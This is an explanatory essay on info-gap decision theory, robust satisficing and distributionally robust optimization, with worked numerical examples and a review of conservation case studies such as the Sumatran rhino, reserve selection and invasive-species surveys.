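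A rule is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss at least as low in every state and lower in some state. A Bayes rule minimizes the average of these expected losses, weighted by some prior. Wald's complete class theorems show that admissible rules are Bayes rules, but Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that these theorems need strong assumptions about compactness and continuity, which roughly mean that the problem has no missing limits or sudden jumps. Without these assumptions, some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any ordinary prior.

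Defenders of info-gap theory cannot rely on these gaps, because Duanmu and colleagues prove a version without such assumptions. It requires only that the decision maker can choose between rules at random, and that priors can give some states an infinitesimal weight, which is positive but smaller than any positive real number.

Being able to choose at random makes a real difference. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases and can take only one of three drugs.

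| | Harm if disease 1 | Harm if disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Drug 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Drug 3 | 6 | 6 |

If the doctor's best guess is disease 1 and the most harm the patient can survive is 7, drug 3 is the most robust choice. But no probability of disease 1 gives drug 3 the lowest expected harm, because for every probability at least one of drugs 1 and 2 has an expected harm of 5 or less. Tossing a coin between those two gives an expected harm of 5 whichever disease the patient has, so drug 3 is not admissible. In a comment on Fox's letter, Sniedovich made the related point that some info-gap choices cannot be reproduced by any Bayes rule.

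The conflict disappears if only survival matters. Drug 3 keeps the patient alive in both cases, while the coin toss gives an even chance of death, so a Bayesian would choose drug 3 whatever the probabilities. The conflict also disappears when the loss is simply failure to meet the requirement and every option faces the same info-gap model. Any option that succeeded wherever the most robust one did would be at least as robust. An option that is more robust than all the others is therefore admissible, and by the theorem, some prior would justify choosing it.

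That prior need not be the non-informative one that Fox suspected. To justify choosing X over Y, it must give more weight to the values between 13 and 14 than to all those below 5 or above 15. The economist Christopher Sims warned about such cases in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), arguing that people who use min-max rules may be acting on priors they would reject if they saw them written down.

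Working out the implied prior is therefore a useful check. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) worked out the priors implied by a min-max policy covering four models used at the European Central Bank, and found that they were weighted strongly towards one model. A central banker who thought that model unlikely would have reason to reconsider the policy.

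The main reply to the complete class objection is that the theorem does not specify which prior to use. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) points out that the theorem shows only that people who avoid dominated strategies behave as if they had some prior. These people need not calculate with a prior, and the one that fits their choices afterwards may be unrelated to their beliefs. This reply defeats the claim that a rational person must follow a Bayesian procedure, but it does not support robust satisficing, since many other procedures also avoid dominated strategies.

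Another of Sims's objections is harder to answer. Someone who applies a min-max rule separately to each of several choices may act in ways that fit no single prior, and can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Robust satisficers can make the same mistake. Suppose a person owns two tickets, one paying 100 if a bill passes and the other paying 100 if it fails. They estimate a 50% chance of passing, don't know how wrong the estimate is, and want each ticket to be worth at least 40 on average. Keeping either ticket has a robustness of only 0.1, because an error of more than 10 percentage points could bring its average value below 40. If someone offers 45 for each ticket, selling is completely robust, because the price meets the requirement however wrong the estimate is. They therefore sell both tickets and receive 90 for a pair that was certain to pay 100.

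Nobody who valued the tickets by a single probability would do this, because at least one of them must be worth 50 or more. The robust satisficer can avoid the loss by considering the two sales together, since keeping both tickets is then obviously better. That answer is adequate when the connection is this plain, but a government department that makes hundreds of separate decisions may not notice which of them are connected.

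## How do operations researchers build robust satisficing models?

A department can keep its decisions from working against each other by putting them into one model. Operations researchers do this routinely when they plan stock levels, deliveries, prices or investments. They usually have past records, so they start from a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. But if the records are short or conditions have changed since, the true distribution may differ from the recorded one.

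Someone who picks the best decision for the recorded distribution runs into the optimizer's curse. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that a standard way of choosing investments from past returns needs more than 3,000 months of data to outperform dividing the money equally. Operations researchers have an established remedy, distributionally robust optimization, and a newer one that they call robust satisficing. The newer method shares its name and motivation with Ben-Haim's, but the two can lead to opposite decisions.

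### Guarding against every nearby distribution

In distributionally robust optimization, the analyst considers all distributions within a chosen distance of a reference distribution, and picks the decision whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest. If P̂ is the reference distribution, d(P, P̂) is the distance from it to another distribution P, and r is the chosen distance, or radius, the decision x solves

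min over x of ( max of E_P[loss(x)] over all P with d(P, P̂) ≤ r )

This is gamma-minimax, which applies Wald's rule to expected losses, with the set of distributions defined by distance from a reference distribution. The reference is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of N past observations a probability of 1/N.

Researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the reference is a certain price of 100, a certain price of 110 is 10 away, and so is a gamble with a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 200. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) describes the aim as hedging against a chosen set of distributions instead of assuming that one is exactly right. With a radius of zero, the method simply minimizes the average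 loss in the data, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) notes.

Guarding against a range of distributions can require more caution than guarding against a range of single values. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, give an example in which the only observation is 0, the true value z cannot be negative, and the loss is (z − 1)². If z can be at most 1, the worst loss is 1. If the analyst instead allows every distribution within a distance of 1 from the observation, using a distance based on average squared movement, the worst expected loss is at least 2, because a tiny chance of a very large z fits within that distance and adds heavily to the expected loss.

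The radius is hard to choose. The true distribution may lie outside the set if the radius is too small, and the method guarantees nothing there, while too large a radius makes the decision too cautious. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, add that a distance between distributions is hard to express in terms a manager would recognize. Ben-Haim makes much the same complaint about the limit on error that Wald's rule requires.

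### Limiting how fast the loss can grow

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision maker for an acceptable target instead of a radius. The target, written τ (tau), is a performance requirement for the expected loss. The model then finds the decision x and the smallest number k ≥ 0 for which

E_P[loss(x)] ≤ τ + k · d(P, P̂) for every distribution P

Long, Sim and Zhou call k the fragility. If k is 0.5, the expected loss can exceed the target by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance between the true distribution and the reference. The decision must meet the target under the reference distribution, where the distance is zero. If k is zero, the decision meets the target under every distribution.

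An info-gap analyst requires the decision to meet the target everywhere up to some horizon of uncertainty and places no condition on what happens beyond it. The fragility model allows the decision to miss the target at any distance above zero, but limits the size of the miss at every distance. Sim and colleagues credit the idea of robust satisficing to Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso. The mathematics also has roots in robust optimization. Ramachandra and colleagues note that, when there is only one observation, the fragility model is a special case of a model that Ben-Tal and others published in 2017.

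### Opposite advice on the same problem

Suppose a factory needs a year's supply of fuel. It can buy at the market price q, which it estimates at 100 and which has no upper limit, or sign a contract at a certain price of 120. If it buys a share x on the market, the cost is

xq + 120(1 − x)

The target is 110. At the estimated price the cost is 120 − 20x, so the factory must buy at least half its fuel on the market to meet the target even when the estimate is right.

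For the info-gap analysis, an error of h in the price adds up to xh to the cost. The robustness is therefore

ĥ = (110 − 120 + 20x)/x = 20 − 10/x

This rises with x, so the most robust plan is to buy everything on the market, with a robustness of 10.

For the fragility model, suppose the price is e above the estimate. The cost then exceeds the target by xe − (20x − 10). Divided by e, this gets closer and closer to x as e grows but never exceeds it, so the fragility is k = x. The least fragile plan that meets the target at the estimate is to buy half the fuel on the market, with a fragility of 0.5 instead of 1. (Considering distributions of prices instead of single prices gives the same answer here, because the cost rises in a straight line with the price.)

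| Share bought on the market | Robustness | Fragility | Cost if the price is 100 | Cost if it is 110 | Cost if it is 120 | Cost if it is 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 140 |
| 0.75 | 6.67 | 0.75 | 105 | 112.5 | 120 | 150 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 160 |

The least fragile plan has no info-gap robustness, since any price above 100 pushes its cost over the target. It costs more than the info-gap plan at every price below 120 and less at every price above 120. If the factory would have to close when its fuel cost more than 110, the info-gap plan is clearly better. If each extra unit of cost does only a little more harm, and the price might double, the least fragile plan is easier to defend.

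The fragility model also requires analysts to judge how extreme values can get, which the info-gap analysis does not. If the price could not rise above 115, buying everything on the market would have a fragility of 1/3, because the cost could exceed the target by at most 5 at a distance of 15. Buying half would still have a fragility of 0.5, so the model would switch to buying everything on the market, which is the info-gap plan.

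Distributionally robust optimization gives a third pattern. At radius r, the worst expected cost is 120 − 20x + xr. The best plan is to buy everything on the market if r is below 20 and everything on contract if r is above 20, so changing the radius from 19 to 21 reverses the whole plan. By contrast, raising the fragility model's target from 100 to 120 moves the factory gradually from buying everything on the market to buying everything on contract.

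### When a target is a radius in disguise

Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, proved that for every target between the lowest loss at the reference and the lowest loss that any decision can guarantee, there is a radius at which the two methods share an optimal decision. Their theorem covers problems in which the decision maker can mix any two decisions, and the mixture never loses more than the same weighted average of their losses.

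In the fuel example, that radius is 20 for every target from 100 to 120. But at exactly 20, every plan has the same worst expected cost, so the reason to choose the half-and-half plan over the others comes from the target, not from distributionally robust optimization.

The theorem can fail for yes-or-no decisions. Wang and colleagues construct a problem with three such decisions in which, for certain targets, the fragility model selects a combination that distributionally robust optimization does not select at any radius. Where the theorem holds, the fragility model selects only decisions that distributionally robust optimization also selects at some radius, so its practical advantage must come from the target being easier to set well than the radius.

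### What limited data can guarantee

Li and colleagues gave the fragility model its first statistical theory. They set the target at

τ = (1 + ε) × the lowest average loss on the data

where ε (epsilon) is the extra loss that the decision maker will tolerate. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the target is 10% above the best result on past data.

Their main guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of fragility. The model's condition holds for every distribution, so it holds for the true one, P*:

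true expected loss ≤ τ + k · d(P*, P̂)

Statisticians had already shown that, if extreme values are rare enough, a sample of N observations is likely to lie within a distance r_N of the distribution that produced it. The true expected loss is therefore at most τ + k·r_N with high probability. Li and colleagues also show that no decision is likely to have a true expected loss below τ/(1 + ε) − L·r_N, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

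They present this two-sided interval as an advantage over the earlier theory of distributionally robust optimization, which gave only an upper limit. But the lower limit depends only on L, r_N and the best average loss on the data, so someone using the earlier theory could calculate it too.

They also compare the chosen decision with the best possible one, whose true expected loss is J*. With high probability, the excess is at most

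ε·J* + (2 + ε)·L·r_N

If the distribution shifts by a distance s after the data are collected, the bound grows by (2 + ε)·L·s, and J* becomes the best loss under the new distribution. A planner using distributionally robust optimization would have to enlarge the radius to cover the shift.

This bound shows that a robust satisficer will not do much worse than the best decision. It gives no reason to prefer satisficing to optimizing, because when losses cannot be negative, it is tightest at ε = 0, which means choosing the decision that did best on the data. The bound can also be loose, since with ten uncertain quantities, halving r_N takes about a thousand times as much data. The evidence that satisficing improves results comes from experiments.

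### Experiments against the older method

Li and colleagues simulated a regression problem, in which a formula predicts a number from several features. Here the fragility model amounts to choosing the smallest coefficients that keep the average error within the target. With ten features and few observations, the fragility model predicted better than a formula fitted in the ordinary way, but its advantage shrank as the sample grew. When they changed the true relationship after fitting, the two formulas predicted about equally well for small changes, and the fragility model almost always predicted better for large ones.

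The second test favoured the two robust methods because the changes always moved the true coefficients towards zero, which is where both methods already push them. Li and colleagues chose the set-up for this reason. A change that made the true coefficients larger would probably have favoured the ordinary formula.

In a direct comparison, distributionally robust optimization and the fragility model had similar errors when each had its best setting. But the mean squared error of distributionally robust optimization could rise to 0.30 when the radius was within 15% of its best value, while the fragility model's stayed near 0.125 when the setting for its target was within 15% of the best. The fuel example shows how such sensitivity can arise. Still, being 15% off is not obviously an equally large mistake for a radius and a target, so the comparison depends partly on how the two settings are expressed.

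Sim and colleagues tested the model on real prices of 27 Bordeaux vintages. In each of 100 runs, they used 22 vintages to learn how price depends on weather and age, then invested in the other five. They had no record of the original costs, so they drew purchase costs at random. An optimizer who trusted the predictions put all the money into one wine. The fragility model spread the money more widely as the target fell, and improved the average return for targets between 80% and 100% of the predicted revenue.

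The best results came from adding a second, lower target to guard against errors in the prediction formula. With the main target at 100% of the predicted revenue and the second at 90%, the average return was more than 2% higher than the optimizer's and the standard deviation was 13% lower. The reduction in risk is substantial, but the optimizer's plan is easy to improve on because it puts everything into one wine. In a run that Sim and colleagues report in detail, an equal split among the five wines earned more than any other plan they list.

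### Where does the target come from?

Many managers already have a target. Sim and colleagues cite a survey of 74 executive MBA students, over 90% of whom said their companies set profit targets every accounting period. A budget or profit target means something to the people who must meet it, unlike a distance between distributions.

In research, however, the target usually comes from the optimizer's own result. Besides adding a percentage, as Li and colleagues do, an analyst can allow for sampling error. Sim and colleagues suggest

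τ = Ẑ − χσ̂/√S

for problems in which higher results are better. Ẑ is the best average result on the data, σ̂ is the standard deviation of that decision's results, S is the number of observations, and χ (chi) expresses how much confidence the decision maker wants. Where possible, they recommend cross-validation, which means trying several targets on data held back from the analysis and keeping the one that works best.

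These methods treat the target as a setting to adjust for better average results, not as a level that the decision maker needs. That makes sense when the aim is a good average, but it departs from Simon's idea of "good enough". It also brings back the problem that led Mogensen and Thorstad to recommend a fixed threshold, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose that in the earlier choice between options A and B the costs have no upper limit, and the target is 25% above the lowest estimate, or 125. The fragility model picks B, because its cost grows by 10 per unit of error, while A's grows by 30. Now add an option C with an estimated cost of 90 that grows by 50 per unit of error. The target falls to 112.5, which is below B's estimated cost, so the model picks A.

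### Learning, classification and prices

Li and colleagues describe 2023 work by Ruan and others that applied the model to Markov decision processes, in which decisions are made in sequence and each action changes the chances of what happens next. In experiments, the version by Ruan and others did better than the standard robust one.

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, consider a learner who tries out settings one at a time when each trial is expensive, as when tuning an industrial process. This kind of search is called Bayesian optimization, because the learner updates a statistical estimate after every trial. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) had already adapted it to changing conditions, but required a known set of possible distributions. Saday and colleagues require a target instead. They proved that the total shortfall from the target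 after T trials is very likely to grow no faster than roughly

γ_T·√T + E_T

where γ_T measures how much the learner could find out in T trials and E_T is the sum of the shifts in conditions. If γ_T grows slowly, the first term becomes negligible per trial. The second does not if conditions keep shifting by the same amount, so the learner may go on missing the target.

In classification, fragility can reveal errors that don't show up in the usual scores. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, compare two classifiers that estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. Both give two sick patients chances of 0.6 and 0.9. The first gives two healthy patients 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both classifiers are right about three of the four patients, rank three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly,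 and have the same average gap between sick and healthy patients, but the second is more confident in its mistake.

Their Fragility Index is the smallest k for which the expected ranking error stays within a target plus k times the shift in the data. On medical data, classifiers trained to reduce fragility predicted about as well as ordinary ones and generally had a lower index, as expected from their training. More usefully, they also led to lower average costs in a simulated clinic where doctors worked with the classifier.

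Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, study a seller who does not know how much a buyer is willing to pay. Robust optimization and the fragility model both lead the seller to draw a price at random, and they coincide for certain pairs of radius and target. Otherwise, a seller using the fragility model tends to sell more often to buyers who value the product less. In simulations, the fragility model earned more when most buyers had low valuations or when plentiful data kept the uncertainty small. Robust optimization earned more in the other cases.

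Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, replace the distance between distributions with a measure of forecasting error. In their fragility model, k is the excess over the target per unit of forecasting error. They calibrate the scale of error with conformal prediction, in which an analyst records how far past forecasts missed and uses, say, the 90th percentile of the misses as a margin for the next forecast. If the new case resembles the old ones, the margin will be wide enough about 90% of the time.

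They also show that, under conditions like those of Wang and colleagues, k equals the rise in the worst-case loss when the matching robust optimizer widens the margin by one unit. In the fuel example, widening the radius by one adds 0.5 to the worst expected cost of the half-and-half plan. On a test problem of choosing items of uncertain value, their approach achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more than two other robust methods but slightly less than an optimizer who trusted the forecast. Zhao and colleagues group info-gap theory with methods that need a prescribed horizon of uncertainty or an explicit estimation model, although an info-gap analyst calculates the horizon instead of prescribing it.

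### Does the fragility model avoid the locality objection?

Sniedovich objects that info-gap robustness ignores everything beyond the first failure. The fragility model includes distant failures but divides the size of each by its distance from the reference. The effect of this division depends on how bad the failures are.

In the earlier example, the estimate is 10, option X succeeds from 5 to 15, and option Y fails only between 13 and 14. Suppose every failure exceeds the target by 1. X's nearest failure is 5 away, so its fragility over single values is 1/5. Y's is 3 away, so its fragility is 1/3. The model picks X, as the info-gap analysis does. When all failures are equally bad, fragility is one divided by robustness, so the objection applies in full.

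Now suppose that X's loss rises by one for every unit beyond 15. At a value of 100, the loss exceeds the target by 85 at a distance of 90, which gives a fragility of 0.94. The model then picks Y. Because only the worst ratio counts, the model can respond to the severity of distant failures but not to their number.

The objection is also weaker when the reference comes from relevant data, since more observations bring it closer to the true distribution. Without such data, the true distribution may be very far from the reference. If the average fuel price turned out to be 300, the half-and-half plan would cost 210, which is much less than the info-gap plan's 300 but almost twice the target.

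## Has info-gap analysis improved conservation decisions?

Conservation managers seldom have the records that operations researchers start from. A rare animal may survive in only a few scattered groups, and nobody can repeat its rescue many times to see how often a method works. Ecologists took up info-gap theory early, and by 2013 Hayes and colleagues had counted more than 20 ecological studies that used it. These studies show that the method can be applied to conservation problems and sometimes changes the recommended action, but not whether it saves more species. McCarthy wrote in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (2014) that nobody had yet examined whether the models behind such quantitative methods are accurate enough.

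### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s, the Sumatran rhinoceros survived only in a few small populations. In 1987, Maguire and two colleagues compared ways of saving it and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Conservationists tried it, but it failed to increase the number of rhinos, and capturing the animals substantially harmed at least some wild populations.

*Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed a simplified version of the problem with three options and four possible causes of decline. One cause is demographic accidents, which are chance events that harm a small population, such as a run of male births. The table gives the estimated probability of each cause and the chance that the population would survive 30 years under each option.

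| Cause of decline | Probability | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average chance of survival | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Regan and colleagues chose the probabilities from their reading of the literature and made up the survival chances for illustration. They also assumed that only one cause was at work, although they thought all four probably affected the rhino at once.

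Captive breeding has the best average, but nearly half of that average comes from its success against poaching, which has only a 0.1 probability of being the cause. Captive breeding does almost nothing against demographic accidents, the most likely cause.

In the info-gap model, every number in the table can differ from its estimate by up to a fraction h, as long as the four probabilities still add up to one. The requirement is a minimum average chance of survival. In the worst case, every survival chance falls by the fraction h, and demographic accidents become more likely at the expense of the other causes. The average chance of survival is then

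new reserve: (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h)

captive breeding: (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h)

Regan and colleagues report that captive breeding does better for errors of up to about 15%, and the new reserve does better beyond that. They recommend captive breeding if the required chance is 0.12 and the new reserve if it is 0.07, with a robustness of about 0.34. No option meets a requirement of 0.2, so a manager would have to accept a lower chance or find another option.

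However, their table and equations put the switch at an error of about 41%, where both options guarantee a chance of 0.071. The robustness scores that follow from the equations are:

| Required chance of survival | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

For managers who would accept a 0.07 chance of survival, the new reserve and captive breeding are practically tied. The new reserve has a clear advantage only for managers who would accept an even smaller chance.

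A simpler analysis would have found the same switch by raising the probability of demographic accidents and reducing the others in proportion. The factor (1 − h) is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect which is better. The ranking depends only on the probability of demographic accidents, and it reverses when that probability rises from 50% to about 70%.

Regan and colleagues describe info-gap theory as a way to find how much uncertainty a decision can tolerate before it would change. Their robustness curves don't quite show this, because they compare worst cases calculated separately for each option. If captive breeding turned out worse than estimated while the new reserve turned out better, errors of about 12% would be enough to make the new reserve the better choice.

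The result also depends on which rate the fractional errors apply to, as it does with annual survival rates. If the same fractions apply to the chance of extinction instead, captive breeding is more robust at every requirement that any option can meet. At a requirement of 0.05, for instance, its robustness is 0.48, compared with about 0.10 for the new reserve.

The failure of captive breeding does not clearly support the info-gap analysis, because Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure, and wrong estimates are only one of them. The analysts may have left out a cause of decline, conditions may have changed, or the estimates may have been right and the outcome unlucky. The reanalysis came 18 years after the original study, so it could not have guided the decision, and nobody knows whether a new reserve would have worked better.

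### Choosing sites for a reserve

Planners often use computer programs to choose which sites to protect. These programs typically treat maps of where species live as correct, although surveys miss animals and habitat models contain errors. In *Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis* (2006), Moilanen, Runge and colleagues adapted info-gap analysis to this problem and illustrated it with a small example.

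In the example, planners can protect three of 15 sites and want to conserve three species. Each site has an estimated probability of containing each species, and each estimate has its own error scale. The expected number of populations of a species is the sum of its probabilities over the chosen sites, and a plan is judged by its result for the worst-off species. Its robustness is likewise that of its most vulnerable species.

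If the estimates are right, protecting sites 2, 10 and 12 gives the best result, 1.3 expected populations of the worst-off species. But if the estimates may be wrong by half an error scale, protecting sites 1, 11 and 12 gives the best guaranteed result, 1.05 expected populations.

Part of the improvement requires no info-gap theory. Replacing site 2 with site 1 in the first plan still gives 1.3, and the estimates for site 1 are more reliable. Moilanen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the more certain of two equally good options is "old news in economics". Info-gap analysis is more useful when the safer plan has a lower estimated value, because it shows how much estimated value planners would give up by choosing that plan.

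A second calculation shows how much can depend on an assumption outside the info-gap model. Suppose the aim is for a species to occupy at least one of three sites, with estimated probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85. If the sites are independent, the chance is

1 − 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.99925

If each estimate is too high by one error scale, the chance falls to 0.9875. But if the sites are so close together that the species always either thrives in all of them or dies out in all of them, the chance falls to 0.8. Planners who allowed only for errors in the three probabilities would miss this larger drop.

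Moilanen and colleagues recommend info-gap analysis as standard practice in computational reserve planning. They base this on the argument that planners should allow for errors in their data, not on a comparison of real reserves. Their example is hypothetical, so nobody could act on its recommendation or measure the result.

### When is an invasive species gone?

Someone trying to eradicate an invasive plant has to decide when to stop looking for it, even though surveys that find nothing may have missed it. Tracy Rout, Colin Thompson and Michael McCarthy applied info-gap theory to this decision in 2009, in what they described as the theory's first use for invasive species. Sniedovich describes and criticizes their model in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*.

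Let d be the number of consecutive surveys that find nothing, and u the probability that the plant is still there afterwards. If each survey costs Cs, a wrong declaration of eradication costs Ce, and the budget is Nc, the requirement is

(d − 1)Cs + uCe ≤ Nc

For example, suppose a survey costs 1, a wrong declaration costs 100 and the budget is 12. Each survey that finds nothing is thought to reduce the probability that the plant remains to 60% of its previous value, so the estimated probability, u, after d such surveys is 0.6^d. The expected cost is lowest with eight surveys. The most robust number of surveys depends on how the analyst describes the possible error in this estimate.

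| What may be wrong | Most robust number of surveys |
|---|---|
| The probability u, by some number of percentage points | 8 |
| The probability u, by some fraction of its estimate | 11 |
| The figure of 60% | 10 |
| Anything, because the estimate is worthless | 1 |

Rout and colleagues used fractional errors and concluded that managers should do at least the number of surveys that minimizes expected cost, and that the robust number of surveys does not depend on the cost of a wrong declaration. In the example, doubling that cost raises the number that minimizes expected cost from eight to nine, while the robust number stays at 11. This is odd, because a manager would normally search harder when a mistake would do more damage. It happens because doubling the cost of a mistake halves the highest acceptable probability u for each plan. When errors are fractions of the estimate, this lowers every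 plan's robustness but does not change how the plans rank.

The last row of the table follows a suggestion by Sniedovich. If the estimate deserves no weight, one could choose the plan that stays within budget for the widest range of u. That plan is a single survey, because it leaves the most money to cover a mistake. Few managers would accept this advice, since they know that searching longer makes it less likely that the plant remains. But the result shows that the recommendation for more surveys depends on trusting the estimate to some extent.

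Sniedovich also argues that the model breaks the nesting rule, and he gives counterexamples to the main results. In one, the formula for the best number of surveys gives −1.92 when the answer should be 1. He accepts that extra conditions or a more careful analysis could correct such errors. His more important objection, which the example supports, is that the problem is simple enough to solve by inspection, so the real difficulty is choosing a measure of robustness.

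If the real unknown is the 60% figure, though, the robust plan has a small but definite advantage. Ten surveys stay within budget if the true figure is at most 70.4%, and eight only if it is at most 68.8%. Rout and colleagues presented their formula as one that managers could apply, but in their summary they report no eradication programme that had used it.

### Protecting the fynbos from climate change

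The fynbos is a shrubland in South Africa with more than 6,200 plant species found nowhere else. Brendan Wintle and colleagues (2011) worked out how best to spend money on protecting it from climate change, using models of how fires, weeds and habitat loss would affect two groups of flowering shrubs. The Conversation's *Spending to save*, a popular account of the study, gives these predictions for 2050:

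| Extra spending per year | Main uses | Average risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Over 90% for many species |
| About US$60 million | Mostly putting out fires early | Below 20% |
| US$120 million | Fire suppression and habitat protection, about equally | Below 10% |

According to the study's abstract, reproduced in the Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics*, the best investment switches twice between options as the budget grows. A manager who always funded the action that looked best on a small budget could therefore waste money when the budget is larger.

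This advice is useful, but it comes from comparing costs with predicted benefits. Wintle and colleagues used info-gap theory to find how the guaranteed result would worsen as errors grew. They described the theory as a generalization of maximin that makes it possible to draw robustness curves. Sniedovich objects in his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that the theory is a special case of maximin, so it cannot also be a generalization of it, and that anyone using a maximin model could draw the same curves. He is right about both, though neither point affects the spending advice. His usual objection, that the analysis is local, matters more to a manager because the study recommends the method for severe uncertainty.

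The popular account describes such analyses as one of many inputs to real decisions and mentions a hope of doing similar work in Australia, but it does not report that any agency changed its spending. The predicted fall in extinctions comes from the models, and nobody can check it against the real number until much nearer 2050.

### When does the analysis change the decision?

Info-gap analysis can improve a decision only if it changes the choice. In several studies whose abstracts the Technion reproduces, it had little effect on the choice. A 2014 study of the Kuiseb River in Namibia compared ways of sharing water between people and plants when future floods were uncertain. Uncertainty reduced the performance of every strategy but hardly changed their ranking. In another 2014 study, of burrowing owls in Nebraska, maximizing the number of owls remained a robust strategy when the budget was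 large enough to manage every site. With a smaller budget, the choice depended slightly on how much uncertainty the manager wanted to tolerate.

Confirming that the best option stays best across the range of errors the analyst considered can be valuable in itself, since managers may then act with more confidence. But the benefit is reassurance, and it does not extend to errors outside that range.

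In other studies, the recommendation changes with the uncertainty model. Chisholm and Wintle (2012) compared conserving native vegetation with planting pines, whose returns both depend on carbon and water prices. When the two prices were equally uncertain in relative terms, conservation was more robust if the required return was high, and the plantation was more robust if it was low. When the carbon price was much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became more robust. They advise ecologists to use everything they know about the uncertainties, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

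The requirement can matter just as much. A 2012 study of whether to allow the introduction of commercial plants that might become weeds found that greater uncertainty made introduction more likely when the aim was to maximize net benefit, but less likely when the aim was to avoid losses. An agency therefore has to decide on its aim before it can use the result.

### A former user's objection

McCarthy, who had co-written the eradication study and other info-gap papers, said in 2014 that he now agreed with critics that the theory can handle less uncertainty than claimed. His main example is a manager who must decide how long to search a site for an invasive plant. The manager counts the hours spent searching and the extra hours of work needed later if the search misses the plant.

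Suppose the plant is present. The manager estimates that searchers detect plants at a rate of two an hour, that removing a plant takes one hour, and that missing it would add seven hours. The expected total must not exceed ten hours. In both of McCarthy's info-gap models, the detection rate can fall to 2/(1 + h). The most robust search lasts about 6.5 hours if the time added by missing the plant can rise to 7(1 + h), but about five hours if it can rise to only 7 + h. McCarthy considers the choice between such models largely arbitrary.

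He compares this choice with choosing a probability distribution. An analyst using probabilities has to choose a central value and a pattern of variation around it, and an info-gap analyst has to choose an estimate and a family of sets around it. Someone with no basis for the first choice probably has none for the second. The comparison is a little too strong, because a family of sets contains less information than a distribution, but his example shows that the missing information can still affect the decision.

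Two of the theory's defenders, Mark Burgman and Helen Regan, replied to such criticism in 2014. McCarthy quotes their argument that probability distributions often cannot be guessed reliably, and that it may be more practical to check how much uncertainty around a model it takes to change the ranking of decisions. McCarthy accepts that such local analysis can help, but he objects to presenting it as a solution when there is no reasonable estimate to start from.

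His article also describes a way to satisfice that needs no estimate of the detection rate. Suppose the manager wants to keep the actual time spent, rather than the expected time, within six hours. Removing the plant takes three hours if searchers find it and ten if they miss it. Searching for three hours leaves just enough time to remove the plant if they find it. This plan minimizes the chance of exceeding the limit, however likely the plant is to be present and however good the searchers are, as long as longer searches are more likely to find it.

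The weakness of this plan is that it depends on the limit the manager chooses. If the manager lowers the limit to four hours, the best search time falls to one hour. McCarthy doubts that managers are indifferent to costs below some limit, and suggests comparing the whole range of possible costs under each plan instead.

### Is the method still in use?

Ecologists have continued to use info-gap theory since these criticisms appeared. *Cost-effective surveillance of invasive species using info-gap theory* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to surveillance for the Asian house gecko on Barrow Island in Australia. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* had criticized an earlier info-gap study of surveillance on the same island, mainly for not discussing maximin, robust optimization or the local nature of the analysis. The Technion also lists a 2024 study by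 Warwick Smith and colleagues on whether diverse forests or plantations store carbon better where fire is a risk.

Ben-Haim (2023), in *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology*, notes that many conservation studies allow for errors in parameters but not in the form of the relationships between them. He describes info-gap models, common in other fields, that allow for errors in form, and applies them to the conservation of an endangered plant. This responds to one of Hayes and colleagues' complaints, although the analyst must still start from an estimated curve and decide how the true one may depart from it.

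Planners who want robust reserves can now also use *robust.prioritizr*, a free software package that applies robust optimization to find conservation plans that hold up across multiple future scenarios. It suits planners who can list credible climate scenarios but have no reason to treat one of them as the best estimate.

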